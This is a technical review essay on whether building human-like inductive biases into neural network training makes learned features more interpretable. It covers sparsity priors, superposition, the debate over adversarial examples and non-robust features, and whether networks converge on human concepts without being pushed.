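# Human-like inductive biases and the interpretability of features learned by neural networks

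## Features, priors and what counts as interpretable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, and training adjusts them until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Engineers design the training process, but they don't specify what the network learns from it. Interpretability research tries to work out which properties of an input a trained network picks up and how it gets from them to an answer. Most interpretability methods are post hoc, meaning that they analyse a finished network without changing it. The alternative is to build in some of the preferences that people bring to learning, such as a preference for explanations with few parts, during training, in the hope that the network's features will be easier to understand. Researchers call any such preference an inductive bias, or a prior. A prior is human-like if researchers chose it because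 they think people share it, or if they extracted it from people's judgements.

### Units, representations and features

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes a network as a stack of layers made up of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below and passes it through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones, and an algorithm changes the weights in many small steps to reduce the loss.

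A layer's representation of an input is the set of values that its units take for that input. A layer of two units represents each input as a point in a plane, and a layer of a thousand units represents it as a point in a thousand-dimensional space.

A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and uses, such as how red a patch is or whether a dog's snout is present. Formally, it is a function from inputs to numbers, but researchers disagree about which functions count. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered counting every function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would be as much a feature as "cat". They also considered counting only properties that people understand, but this would exclude any chemical structure that AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might use before chemists have described it. They tentatively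 settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit of its own. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers also use the word for single neurons, directions and parts of circuits. A study of whether people can understand a network's features needs a definition that does not already require them to be understandable.

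A feature can be spread across several units. Elhage and colleagues think of features as directions in the space of a layer's activity, so that a representation is a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. In the classic example, from networks that turn words into lists of numbers, moving in one direction takes "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review counterexamples in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and treat this view as an approximation that holds in some settings.

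### Why the data never settle the matter

Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many general rules. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2020) gives a small example. Most people who are told that AA, GG, LL and MM are good words and that AG, LM, GL and MA are bad ones will at once call YY good and YZ bad. A standard network that receives each letter as a separate input position cannot make this inference. Swapping Y and Z in the second position of every word changes neither the training data, which contain neither letter, nor the training procedure, so the procedure has no basis for rating YY and YZ differently. In the paper's experiments, networks with one to three hidden layers were trained on AA to XX and 48 mismatched words, and their ratings of the new words showed no discernible pattern. When the experimenters instead encoded each letter as a string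 of 26 digits containing three ones, the networks got the rule partly right. The result therefore depended on how the letters were encoded, even though that choice hardly looks like a theory about words.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors with similar error. These predictors may behave quite differently on inputs unlike the training data, and nothing in the pipeline distinguishes them. They may also compute different features. Some may rely on non-robust features, which predict the label but can be reversed by a change too small for people to notice.

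Every neural network is trained with some prior. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, infer this from the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that every learning algorithm generalises better on some kinds of data and worse on others. An ordinary network therefore already has a prior, much of it unintended, and adding human-like priors would change it.

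### Where a prior can enter

Suppose an engineer wants a network to recognise a cat anywhere in a picture. Goyal and Bengio point out that she can build this into the architecture by using convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position, or into the data by adding shifted copies of each training image. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes how to build it into the training objective. The network starts with all connections present, and the loss includes a penalty on every weight that a convolutional network would lack and on every difference between weights that it would share. The optimisation algorithm also contributes a bias, though engineers rarely choose an algorithm for that reason.

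Wilson distinguishes restriction biases, which rule solutions out, from soft biases, which only rank them. He argues for soft biases because sufficient data can override them where they are wrong. He cites work in which a soft preference for rotational symmetry did as well as a built-in constraint on molecular data, where the symmetry is exact, and much better on data where it was approximate or absent. Building a property into the architecture also does not guarantee that the network will have it. Convolutional networks lose some of their insensitivity to position through sampling artefacts, and Wilson notes that transformers, which lack the built-in constraint, can be less sensitive to position after training than convolutional networks.

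Priors aimed at interpretability can also be divided into semantic and structural constraints, as Barez and colleagues do. Semantic constraints force a network to work through concepts that people have already named, which makes its features familiar but misses whatever those concepts leave out. Structural constraints, such as sparsity and modularity, let the network find its own features within a form that is easier to inspect. This can reveal new features, but there is no guarantee that anyone will recognise them.

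### A penalty is the logarithm of a prior

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a probability distribution over possible answers before any data arrive. The link to training is exact in simple cases. Write w for the weights and D for the data. Bayes' rule makes the probability of the weights given the data proportional to a product:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) · p(w)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

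−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w) + constant

The first term on the right is an ordinary loss, which measures how badly the weights fit the data. The term −log p(w) acts as a penalty because it is large for weights that are improbable under the prior. So minimising a loss plus a penalty finds the most probable weights given the data and the corresponding prior. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (2017) states this correspondence in general form.

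The shape of the prior fixes the shape of the penalty. *Optimization and Regularization Under Arbitrary Objectives* (2025) works through the bell-shaped Gaussian prior. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² in the data and a Gaussian prior of variance τ² on each weight, the quantity to minimise is, up to a constant factor,

(sum of squared errors) + (σ²/τ²) · (sum of squared weights)

The penalty is strong when the data are noisy or when the prior holds the weights close to zero. If the prior is instead a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−|w|/κ), the penalty becomes the sum of the weights' absolute values, divided by κ. Statisticians call this the L1 penalty and the sum of squares the L2 penalty.

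The L1 and L2 penalties behave differently near zero. Shrinking a weight from 0.01 to zero lowers the L2 penalty by 0.0001 and the L1 penalty by 0.01, a hundred times as much. An L1 penalty can therefore drive weights to exactly zero, while an L2 penalty mostly leaves them small, which is why L1 is the standard sparsity penalty. However, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that in the Bayesian reading, only the single most probable setting of the weights contains exact zeros, and the full distribution over weights under a Laplace prior is not sparse.

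Expressing a more specific belief requires a more specific penalty. Wilson's running example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. If the data lie on a straight line, many curves pass through all the points, but the line has the lowest penalty. If the data are curved and there are enough of them, the fitted polynomial also uses the higher-power terms.

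### One rotation, two penalties

The same penalties can apply to the activity of units as well as to weights. A layer with two units can represent two features, A and B, each either absent (0) or present (1), in an aligned or a rotated code. In the aligned code, each feature has its own unit, so A alone gives the activity (1, 0) and B alone gives (0, 1). Rotating this code by 45 degrees changes the activity to (0.71, 0.71) for A alone and (−0.71, 0.71) for B alone.

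The rotation destroys no information. Every unit in the rotated version responds to both features, but rotating back restores the original code in full, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The next layer's weights can reverse the rotation, and the network as a whole is then identical, as Elhage and colleagues observe for any such transformation. No test of accuracy could distinguish the two versions, but a person looking at single units could read only the original.

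| Features present | Code | Activity | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | aligned | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A only | rotated | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 1.41 |
| A and B | aligned | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | rotated | (0, 1.41) | 2 | 1.41 |

The sum of squares is the same for both codes in every case because it is a squared length, and rotation does not change lengths. Brugiapaglia and colleagues use the same fact to show that L2-penalised training is unaffected by rotations of its inputs. The sum of absolute values, however, distinguishes the codes. When A occurs alone, this sum is 1 for the aligned code and 1.41 for the rotated code, so a sparsity penalty favours the aligned code.

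When A and B occur together, the rotated code has the lower penalty. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the average penalty is 2p for the aligned code and 1.41 × (2p − p²) for the rotated one, so the aligned code has the lower average only when p is below about 0.59. A sparsity prior thus pulls features onto separate units only if the features are fairly rare, which is an assumption about the world that can be false.

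The example also assumes that no operation acts on each unit separately. A ReLU would turn the −0.71 into zero and damage the rotated code. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that its architecture makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it.

### Superposition and the tools for taking networks apart

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. Rotation is one source of polysemantic units, as *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also notes. Superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, is the more troublesome source, and no rotation can undo it.

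Shi and colleagues give the smallest example, in which a single unit stores feature A as +1 and feature B as −1. One ReLU detects A from positive values and another detects B from negative ones. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which almost never happens if the features are rare. Large layers can store far more features, because a space with many dimensions contains an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles. The slight overlap between these directions causes interference, in which one active feature looks like the faint presence of several others.

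A sparse autoencoder is the usual post hoc tool for undoing superposition. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity h as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues set out, an encoder turns h into a long list of coefficients z, a decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h, and training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ · (sum of the absolute values of z)

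Here λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Designers usually fix the length of the dictionary items, because otherwise training could shrink every coefficient and lengthen every item to match, which would lower the penalty without making the coefficients sparser.

A circuit is a small set of units and connections that carries out one identifiable behaviour, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. Circuits are hard to isolate in a dense model, an ordinary network in which nearly all weights are non-zero, because almost everything connects to everything else. Researchers check a proposed circuit by ablation, which means removing or freezing part of the network to see what changes.

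### Three things people mean by "interpretable"

In the weakest sense, a feature is interpretable if a person can say what it responds to, for example by looking at the images that activate it most and writing "dog snouts". A stronger claim is that she can use this knowledge to predict what the network will do with a new image. Faithfulness is a different property. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network actually computes, whether or not the description looks sensible.

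A feature can meet one criterion for interpretability and fail another. Shi and colleagues stress that a feature may be easy to describe in words although the network makes no use of it. Someone who believes that a classifier recognises cows by their shape will predict its answers well as long as the cows stand on grass, even if the classifier relies on the grass. A complete list of a network's weights is faithful to the network but doesn't help people understand it. Barez and colleagues allow for a less trivial version of this last case, in which a network relies on a coherent, reusable concept that people have no words for. A human-like prior might reduce the number of such concepts, or it might only produce features that look familiar while the network computes its answers by other means.

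Researchers test how interpretable a feature is by asking people to describe what it responds to, or to predict when it will be active or what the network will answer. Because people are slow and a sparse autoencoder can have millions of dictionary items, many studies use a language model instead. The model reads the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. A model then tries to predict the feature's activity on other inputs from the description alone. Accurate predictions are evidence that the feature has a compact description, but only indirect evidence that a person would find it clear.

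Circuit size is the number of units or connections that suffice to reproduce a behaviour. A smaller circuit has fewer parts to interpret, but all of them may be uninterpretable. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, warn that structural measures such as this, sparsity and modularity do not reliably indicate what people understand. Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires intervening on the network. A first test is to ablate a feature and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Shi and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for explanations that correctly predict the effects of interventions not used to construct them.

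## Why training for accuracy alone can select features people cannot read

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that no explanation of an ordinary image classifier can be both faithful and meaningful to people, and that this has to be fixed during training. They came to this view by studying adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) reproduces the best-known case, in which a network classified an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

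Many researchers had regarded adversarial examples as defects, caused by overfitting or by the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues traced them to features that predict the correct label on new images. Their argument has four premises:

1. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so a classifier will come to use any property of the image that predicts the label. Nothing in the loss favours a tail or ears over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see.
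2. Standard image collections contain such patterns.
3. Networks rely on these patterns even when visible features would also predict the label.
4. An explanation that leaves the patterns out is unfaithful, and one that includes them means nothing to people.

They conclude that models which are both robust and interpretable "will require explicitly encoding human priors into the training process".

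The loss rewards accuracy alone, but the architecture and the optimisation algorithm also bias what a network learns. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) allow that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the patterns in question. Experiments can test whether image collections contain such patterns and whether networks use them. The weakest point of the argument is the separate claim that the patterns must be meaningless to people.

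### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. They scale a feature's value on an image x, written f(x), to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

E stands for the average over images and their labels. The average is high when f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other.

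A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it stays useful when an adversary alters every image in the most damaging way:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here δ is a change to the image, and Δ(x) is the set of changes the adversary may make, usually all those below some size. The infimum, written inf, gives the value under the worst of these changes. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but fails the second condition for every γ of zero or more. Such a feature helps the classifier on ordinary images, but an adversary can make it mislead the classifier.

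A classifier in this scheme multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts the sign of the total. The simplest loss is the negative of the average of the label y times that total. This loss depends on a feature's usefulness but not its robustness, which formalizes the first premise. Human perception affects the definitions only through Δ(x), the set of permitted changes to an input, which a researcher chooses so that people would not notice them.

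### A worked example with two features

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly, in which each class follows a Gaussian distribution. The two distributions have the same spread and opposite means. If the features vary independently within each class, the best weight for each is its mean divided by its variance. To see why, take one feature with mean +m in one class and −m in the other, and variance s² in both. The logarithm of how much more probable a value x is in the positive class than in the negative one is

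[ (x + m)² − (x − m)² ] / (2s²) = 2mx / s²

So each feature contributes its value times m/s², apart from a factor of 2 that never changes the sign of the total.

Suppose that in the positive class feature A has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while feature B has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The weights are 1/1² = 1 for A and 0.1/0.05² = 40 for B. A typical positive example scores 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and the classifier gets it right. Lowering B by 0.2, from 0.1 to −0.1, changes the score to 1 − 4 = −3, and the classifier gets it wrong. Lowering A by the same 0.2 reduces the score only to 4.8.

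| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean in the positive class | 1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.05 |
| Weight | 1 | 40 |
| Accuracy of a classifier using this feature alone | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| Usefulness, E[ y · f(x) ] | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness after the worst change of 0.2 | 0.57 | −0.89 |

The last row follows from a formula for linear features in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019). The worst permitted change reduces a feature's usefulness by the size of the change times the steepness of the feature. B is steep because a small step in it covers most of the distance between the classes.

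The classifier is right 98.7% of the time with both features and 84.1% of the time without B, so a designer who cares only about accuracy would keep B. But if an adversary shifts B by 0.2 in the harmful direction on every image, accuracy drops to 9%. Ilyas and colleagues describe the problem as a mismatch between two measures of distance. A step of 0.2 is equally small for both features when measured on the image, but relative to the spread of the data it is a fifth of a standard deviation for A and four standard deviations for B. They also construct a case in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, yet standard training finds one that is accurate but fragile. Training can therefore select a fragile feature even when accuracy does not require it.

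### Training on images with the wrong labels

The central experiment tests whether non-robust features exist in real image collections and whether networks learn them. Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the larger ImageNet collection into nine broad classes of animal. They proceeded in five steps:

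1. They trained an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, on the correctly labelled training images.
2. For each training image they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list. Under the fixed rule, every dog gets the target "frog".
3. They altered the image in 100 small steps, each of which made the classifier more confident in the target class, and kept the total change below a strict limit.
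4. They labelled the altered image with the target class. To a person the result looks like an unaltered photograph with the wrong label.
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone, and tested it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

The limit for CIFAR-10 was a total length of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an image, alters each value by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 brightness steps.

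| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Chance accuracy is harder to state for Restricted ImageNet because its classes are very uneven. Of the 203 ImageNet classes it uses, "dog" covers 118 and "frog" covers three.

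The fixed labels are the harder test. With random labels, the visible content of an image has almost no relation to its label, so a network has little to learn from except the faint changes. With fixed labels, the visible content predicts the training label perfectly, since every picture labelled "frog" shows a dog. A network that learned from the visible content would call dogs frogs on the test images and get nearly everything wrong. The new classifier gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the class one step along only 16.2% of the time, so the faint changes had influenced it more than the visible animal.

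As a control, the experimenters repeated the procedure with a robust classifier, one trained to withstand small changes to its inputs, so changes of the same size could do little to its features. The new classifier's accuracy on normal test images fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with fixed ones. With fixed labels, it followed the visible content, giving the shifted class 65.5% of the time. The training procedure alone therefore does not produce the original result.

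Engstrom and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, using a training set from which they had tried to remove the non-robust features. To make each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until it produced almost the same activations in a robust network's last hidden layer as the original image did. A classifier trained on these pictures in the ordinary way reached 85.4% accuracy on normal test images. On test images altered by up to 0.25, it reached 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for a classifier trained on the original photographs. They take this as evidence that the vulnerability lies partly in the data, since the same architecture and algorithm gave different results on different pictures.

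### What a readable explanation can leave out

Many post hoc methods show which parts of an image most affect a network's output. For ordinary classifiers, the raw result often looks like noise, so designers have added priors that favor smooth or natural-looking results. These priors apply to the explanation, not the network. Ilyas and colleagues argue that such priors hide features the network uses. They infer this from the existence of those features and did not test a particular explanation method.

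In the two-feature example, a faithful description of the classifier is that its score equals A + 40B. A method that favours features people can see would report only A, which supplies one of the five points in a typical score. Someone who relied on this explanation would wrongly expect the classifier to be right 84% of the time and would miss the danger of a change to B, even though the explanation looks sensible.

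Smoothing can also remove real measurement errors, and a smoothed picture does not show which it has removed. One test is to delete from the image whatever the explanation omits and check whether the network's answer changes. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures, comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one and then filtering out fine detail. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of the pictures, and strong filtering cut its accuracy on these from 100% to 23.7%. Only the robust network was right on another 4.3%, and a milder filter raised the ordinary network's accuracy on these from zero to 31.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail sometimes supports the correct answer and sometimes overrides it.

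The size of these effects may partly reflect how the experimenters chose the pictures. The ordinary network got every picture in one group right and every picture in the other wrong, so almost any disturbance would lower its score on the first group and raise its score on the second. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the pictures from the group that only the robust network got right, but a similar number of new ones took their place. That would also happen if many of these pictures were borderline cases. The filtering results still show that an ordinary network's answers on natural photographs can depend on detail that a smooth explanation would omit.

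### Whether the altered images really carry features

The small changes made to images in the relabelling experiment might also have carried faint traces of visible features. Random labels have no relation to the visible content at first, so even slightly more cat-like shapes in images labelled "cat" would give a network something to learn. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), a comment published in the online journal *Distill*, tested this with ten provably robust features taken from a linear classifier. A new linear classifier that used only these features, trained on the images with random labels, scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. This is a lower bound, because more complex robust features might carry more. (Goh compares this figure with 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result; the correct comparison for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%.) With fixed labels, the same test gave 6.8%, which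 is below chance. Part of the 63.3% may therefore come from visible features, but the 43.7% result with fixed labels still holds. Engstrom and colleagues agree in their reply, and add that they designed the fixed labels partly for this reason.

Another objection is that networks can learn from wrong labels even when nobody has altered the images. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, kept only the 18,768 of the 50,000 training images that it misclassified, and labelled each with the network's wrong answer. A new network trained on these images alone reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. In another experiment, Wallace used a network that recognised handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing. A second network trained on the clothing pictures, with labels such as "8" for a dress, then recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace's explanation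 is that the labels carry information about the first network, which the second one partly recovers.

Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but deny that it counts against them. A half-trained network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass "frog". A second network could learn the useful link between green and frogs from that mistake. Learning the first network's features helps the second network on new images only if those features are useful. Wallace's result does show that success after training on wrong labels does not by itself imply imperceptible features, since green backgrounds are visible. The case for imperceptible features depends on the fixed-label design, in which the visible content points to the wrong class.

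In the most informative reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) produced adversarial examples that carry no useful feature. The method alters an image so that it fools one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still classify it correctly. These images fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for images altered in the standard way. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with them, it failed. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions of the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The table gives accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images after training with fixed target labels.

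| Experiment | Standard alterations | Alterations that fool only one network |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | 43.7% | – |
| Nakkiran, limit on each pixel | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Nakkiran, limit on total length | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| Crawford and colleagues | 33.4% | 7.8% |

Two independent repetitions have therefore reproduced the main result, though with lower figures. Crawford and colleagues came closer to the original figure with random labels, at 62.0%. The claim that networks prefer the imperceptible features is less well supported. In Nakkiran's version with a limit on the change to each pixel, the new network gave the shifted class, which matches the visible content, 40.4% of the time and the correct class 23.7% of the time. Which kind of feature a network relies on more seems to depend on how the experimenter alters the images.

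Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile pattern. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with some random variation in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. The argument about interpretability requires only that some do.

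Crawford and colleagues estimated how many successful attacks mainly exploit a quirk of one network. They trained four extra copies of a network and measured how much an attack aimed at the original changed the copies' combined answer, compared with how much that answer differs between real images of the two classes. When attackers could change each pixel by up to 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks moved the copies by less than a tenth of that difference, so Crawford and colleagues counted them as exploiting quirks. At 8/255 the share was 0.2%, so larger changes mostly exploit features that separately trained networks share. The method assumes that what the copies share comes from the data, and Crawford and colleagues expect real cases to lie on a spectrum between quirks and shared features.

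Crawford and colleagues also re-examined the training set from which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to remove non-robust features. A network trained in the ordinary way on their version of it kept 42.2% accuracy under changes of 3/255, but only 2.0% under changes of 8/255, where a network trained directly to withstand attacks kept 61.6%. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 exploited non-robust features, which had reappeared even though the pictures came from a robust network. They explain that features depend on how a network processes the input as well as on the dataset, so cleaning the data does not replace a prior in training.

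### Features of the world or products of the method

A pattern can help a classifier on new images without being a property of the objects in them. Buckner calls such patterns artifacts and compares them to a lens flare, which reliably indicates where the light source is but is produced partly by the camera. Buckner argues that artifacts are a third category beside signal and noise. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon, an overshoot that appears when a sum of smooth waves is used to approximate a sudden jump. The overshoot accurately marks where the jump is but makes it look taller than it is. The relabelling results rule out pure noise, but they do not distinguish signal from artifact.

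Buckner suggests looking for the same feature with many different methods, because an artifact of one method is unlikely to appear in the others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They built one training set containing only the robust features of a classifier trained on labelled images, and another containing only its non-robust features. They then trained new networks on each set with four methods. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three trained networks without labels to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches or remove added noise. For each method, they measured how well a simple classifier could predict the classes from the learned representation, and divided that score by the score after training on the original images.

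On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, the worst scores were 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones, although the non-robust features still reached 0.645 with labels. Adversarial examples likewise worked well across different architectures trained with labels but poorly across training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

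This weakens the idea that the features are part of the structure of the world, but it barely affects the argument about interpretability. A classifier trained with labels still relies on its shortcuts, so a faithful explanation has to include them. The result also supports the first premise, because it suggests that the training objective strongly influences which features a network learns. Networks trained without labels may also have their own shortcuts. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from such networks too, and found that these transferred no better.

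Buckner warns against dismissing a feature because people cannot perceive it. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and respond to contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people. These contrasts are real and matter to the birds' mating displays.

### Whether "non-robust" means "uninterpretable"

Ilyas and colleagues' abstract describes non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The "thus" does not follow from their definition, which depends only on whether a permitted change can reverse a feature. A feature can be easy to understand even if the change that reverses it is too small to notice. Nakkiran gives the example of aeroplanes, which usually appear against blue sky, so altering a picture of a dog towards "plane" may make it slightly bluer. Average blueness could easily be feature B, differing reliably between classes by an amount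 too small to see. Even though nobody could judge it by eye from a photograph, anyone can understand it, measure it and use it to predict what the classifier will do.

A feature can also be robust but hard to interpret. For example, a polysemantic unit that responds strongly to both cat faces and car fronts may withstand every small change to the image without becoming any easier to interpret. The evidence connecting robustness and interpretability is empirical. When Li and colleagues generated pictures from random noise to match each kind of feature, the pictures for robust features showed recognisable shapes and colours, while those for non-robust features looked like noise.

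The formal definition also covers cases that have little to do with alien patterns. Goh shows that mixing a visible, robust feature with a useless, fragile one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though people can read its predictive part. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that takes the same values on all real data. Engstrom and colleagues concede that a better definition is needed, but point out that Goh's mixtures could not have produced the fixed-label result. The alterations would have reversed only the useless part of each mixture, and the new network would have learned to associate the useful part with the wrong class.

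Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that noise-like changes act on features that may each be readable. An attacker can exploit the interference that superposition causes. Suppose 200 features each overlap with "gibbon" by 0.05. Raising each by 0.1 then raises "gibbon" by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, which may be enough to change the answer. The change to the image looks like noise because it combines traces of 200 unrelated features. On this account, training on altered images works because the changes contain mixtures of useful features.

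Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes adversarial examples, using small networks that store up to 100 features in 20 units. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet-18 classifiers, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately than that of ordinary ones at the same level of sparsity, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could not change superposition directly in a full-sized network, so the evidence that it causes adversarial examples there is indirect. If superposition explains even part of the effect, some of what looks unintelligible is a mixture of ordinary features, and a post hoc method that separated them could produce an explanation that is both faithful and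 readable.

Buckner reports experiments in which Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked which label a computer had given each one. For most of the images, people chose correctly more often than chance. This is evidence against the idea that whatever fools a network must be foreign to human perception. The images were largely visible, though meaningless, patterns, so the result is weak evidence about changes too faint to see. Picking a label from a list is also easier than describing a feature, so the result doesn't show that people could describe the features the network used.

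The strongest part of Ilyas and colleagues' argument is therefore that training for accuracy can select features people do not perceive, and that an explanation restricted to features people do perceive will miss them. They also conclude that interpretability requires human priors in training, but this follows only if no post hoc method can translate such features into terms people understand, and if networks do not come to favour human concepts on their own as they improve.

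## Whether networks arrive at human concepts without being pushed

Some AI safety researchers expect networks to adopt human concepts as they get better at their tasks, without any special prior. Rohin Shah has guessed that AI systems will become easier to interpret as they start using the features people use, but also expects very intelligent systems to find better concepts that are alien to people. If networks do adopt human concepts this way, engineers who add human-like priors now are working to instill something that more capable networks would learn anyway.

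### Concepts that the world supplies

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect neural networks to learn human concepts without being pushed to. Most details of an object make no difference to anything far away from it. Someone predicting where a tree's shadow will fall needs to know the tree's height and rough shape, but not the position of every cell. According to the hypothesis, a few such summaries carry nearly all the useful information about most things, human concepts are roughly these summaries, and very different learners will find them too. The concept "tree" would then depend more on patterns in the world than on peculiarities of the human brain.

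Image classifiers provide some evidence that networks learn human concepts without being pushed. Many of their early units detect edges, curves or patches of colour. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?*, which treats the question as open, quotes a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues that describes a network assembling a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. Later features are often stranger. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that these are bad features, which survive because ImageNet is narrow enough for them to score well.

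The hypothesis is less convincing for concepts that depend on people. Betrayal, for example, is a pattern in how people treat one another, and a network that never had to predict human behaviour would gain little from representing it. A network trained on human writing does benefit from representing it, so the objection applies mainly to systems trained on other data. But many of the concepts that matter most for human values depend on people in this way.

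A more general objection is that concepts cannot be ranked on a single scale from worse to better. A network that matches people's accuracy needs concepts about as useful as theirs, but they could be different ones. People cannot easily list the useful patterns they have failed to notice, and they took most of their history to arrive at the concept of entropy. One possible test is to compare a network's mistakes with those of small children. If the network merely lacks data, its concepts should resemble a child's. If they differ from a child's without being clearly worse, there is probably more than one way to become competent. Even a network that shared two thirds of its concepts with people might be hard to understand because of the remaining third.

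### Whether models come to agree with one another

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even when they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. For their main evidence, they showed a set of photographs to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each item, they listed the other items with the closest representations in each model, and worked out what fraction appeared on both lists. If three of a beagle's five nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the beagle's score is 0.6. They found that average scores rose as models got better.

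*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) identifies two ways in which similarity scores can mislead. Unrelated representations can score above zero, by an amount that depends on how many units the layers have. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 pairs, and the highest of 576 noisy scores will be high even if the models haven't converged. After correcting for both effects, the study found that most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry was due to width and depth, but that models still agreed about which inputs are close neighbours. It proposes this weaker form of convergence as the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, a refinement of the Platonic one.

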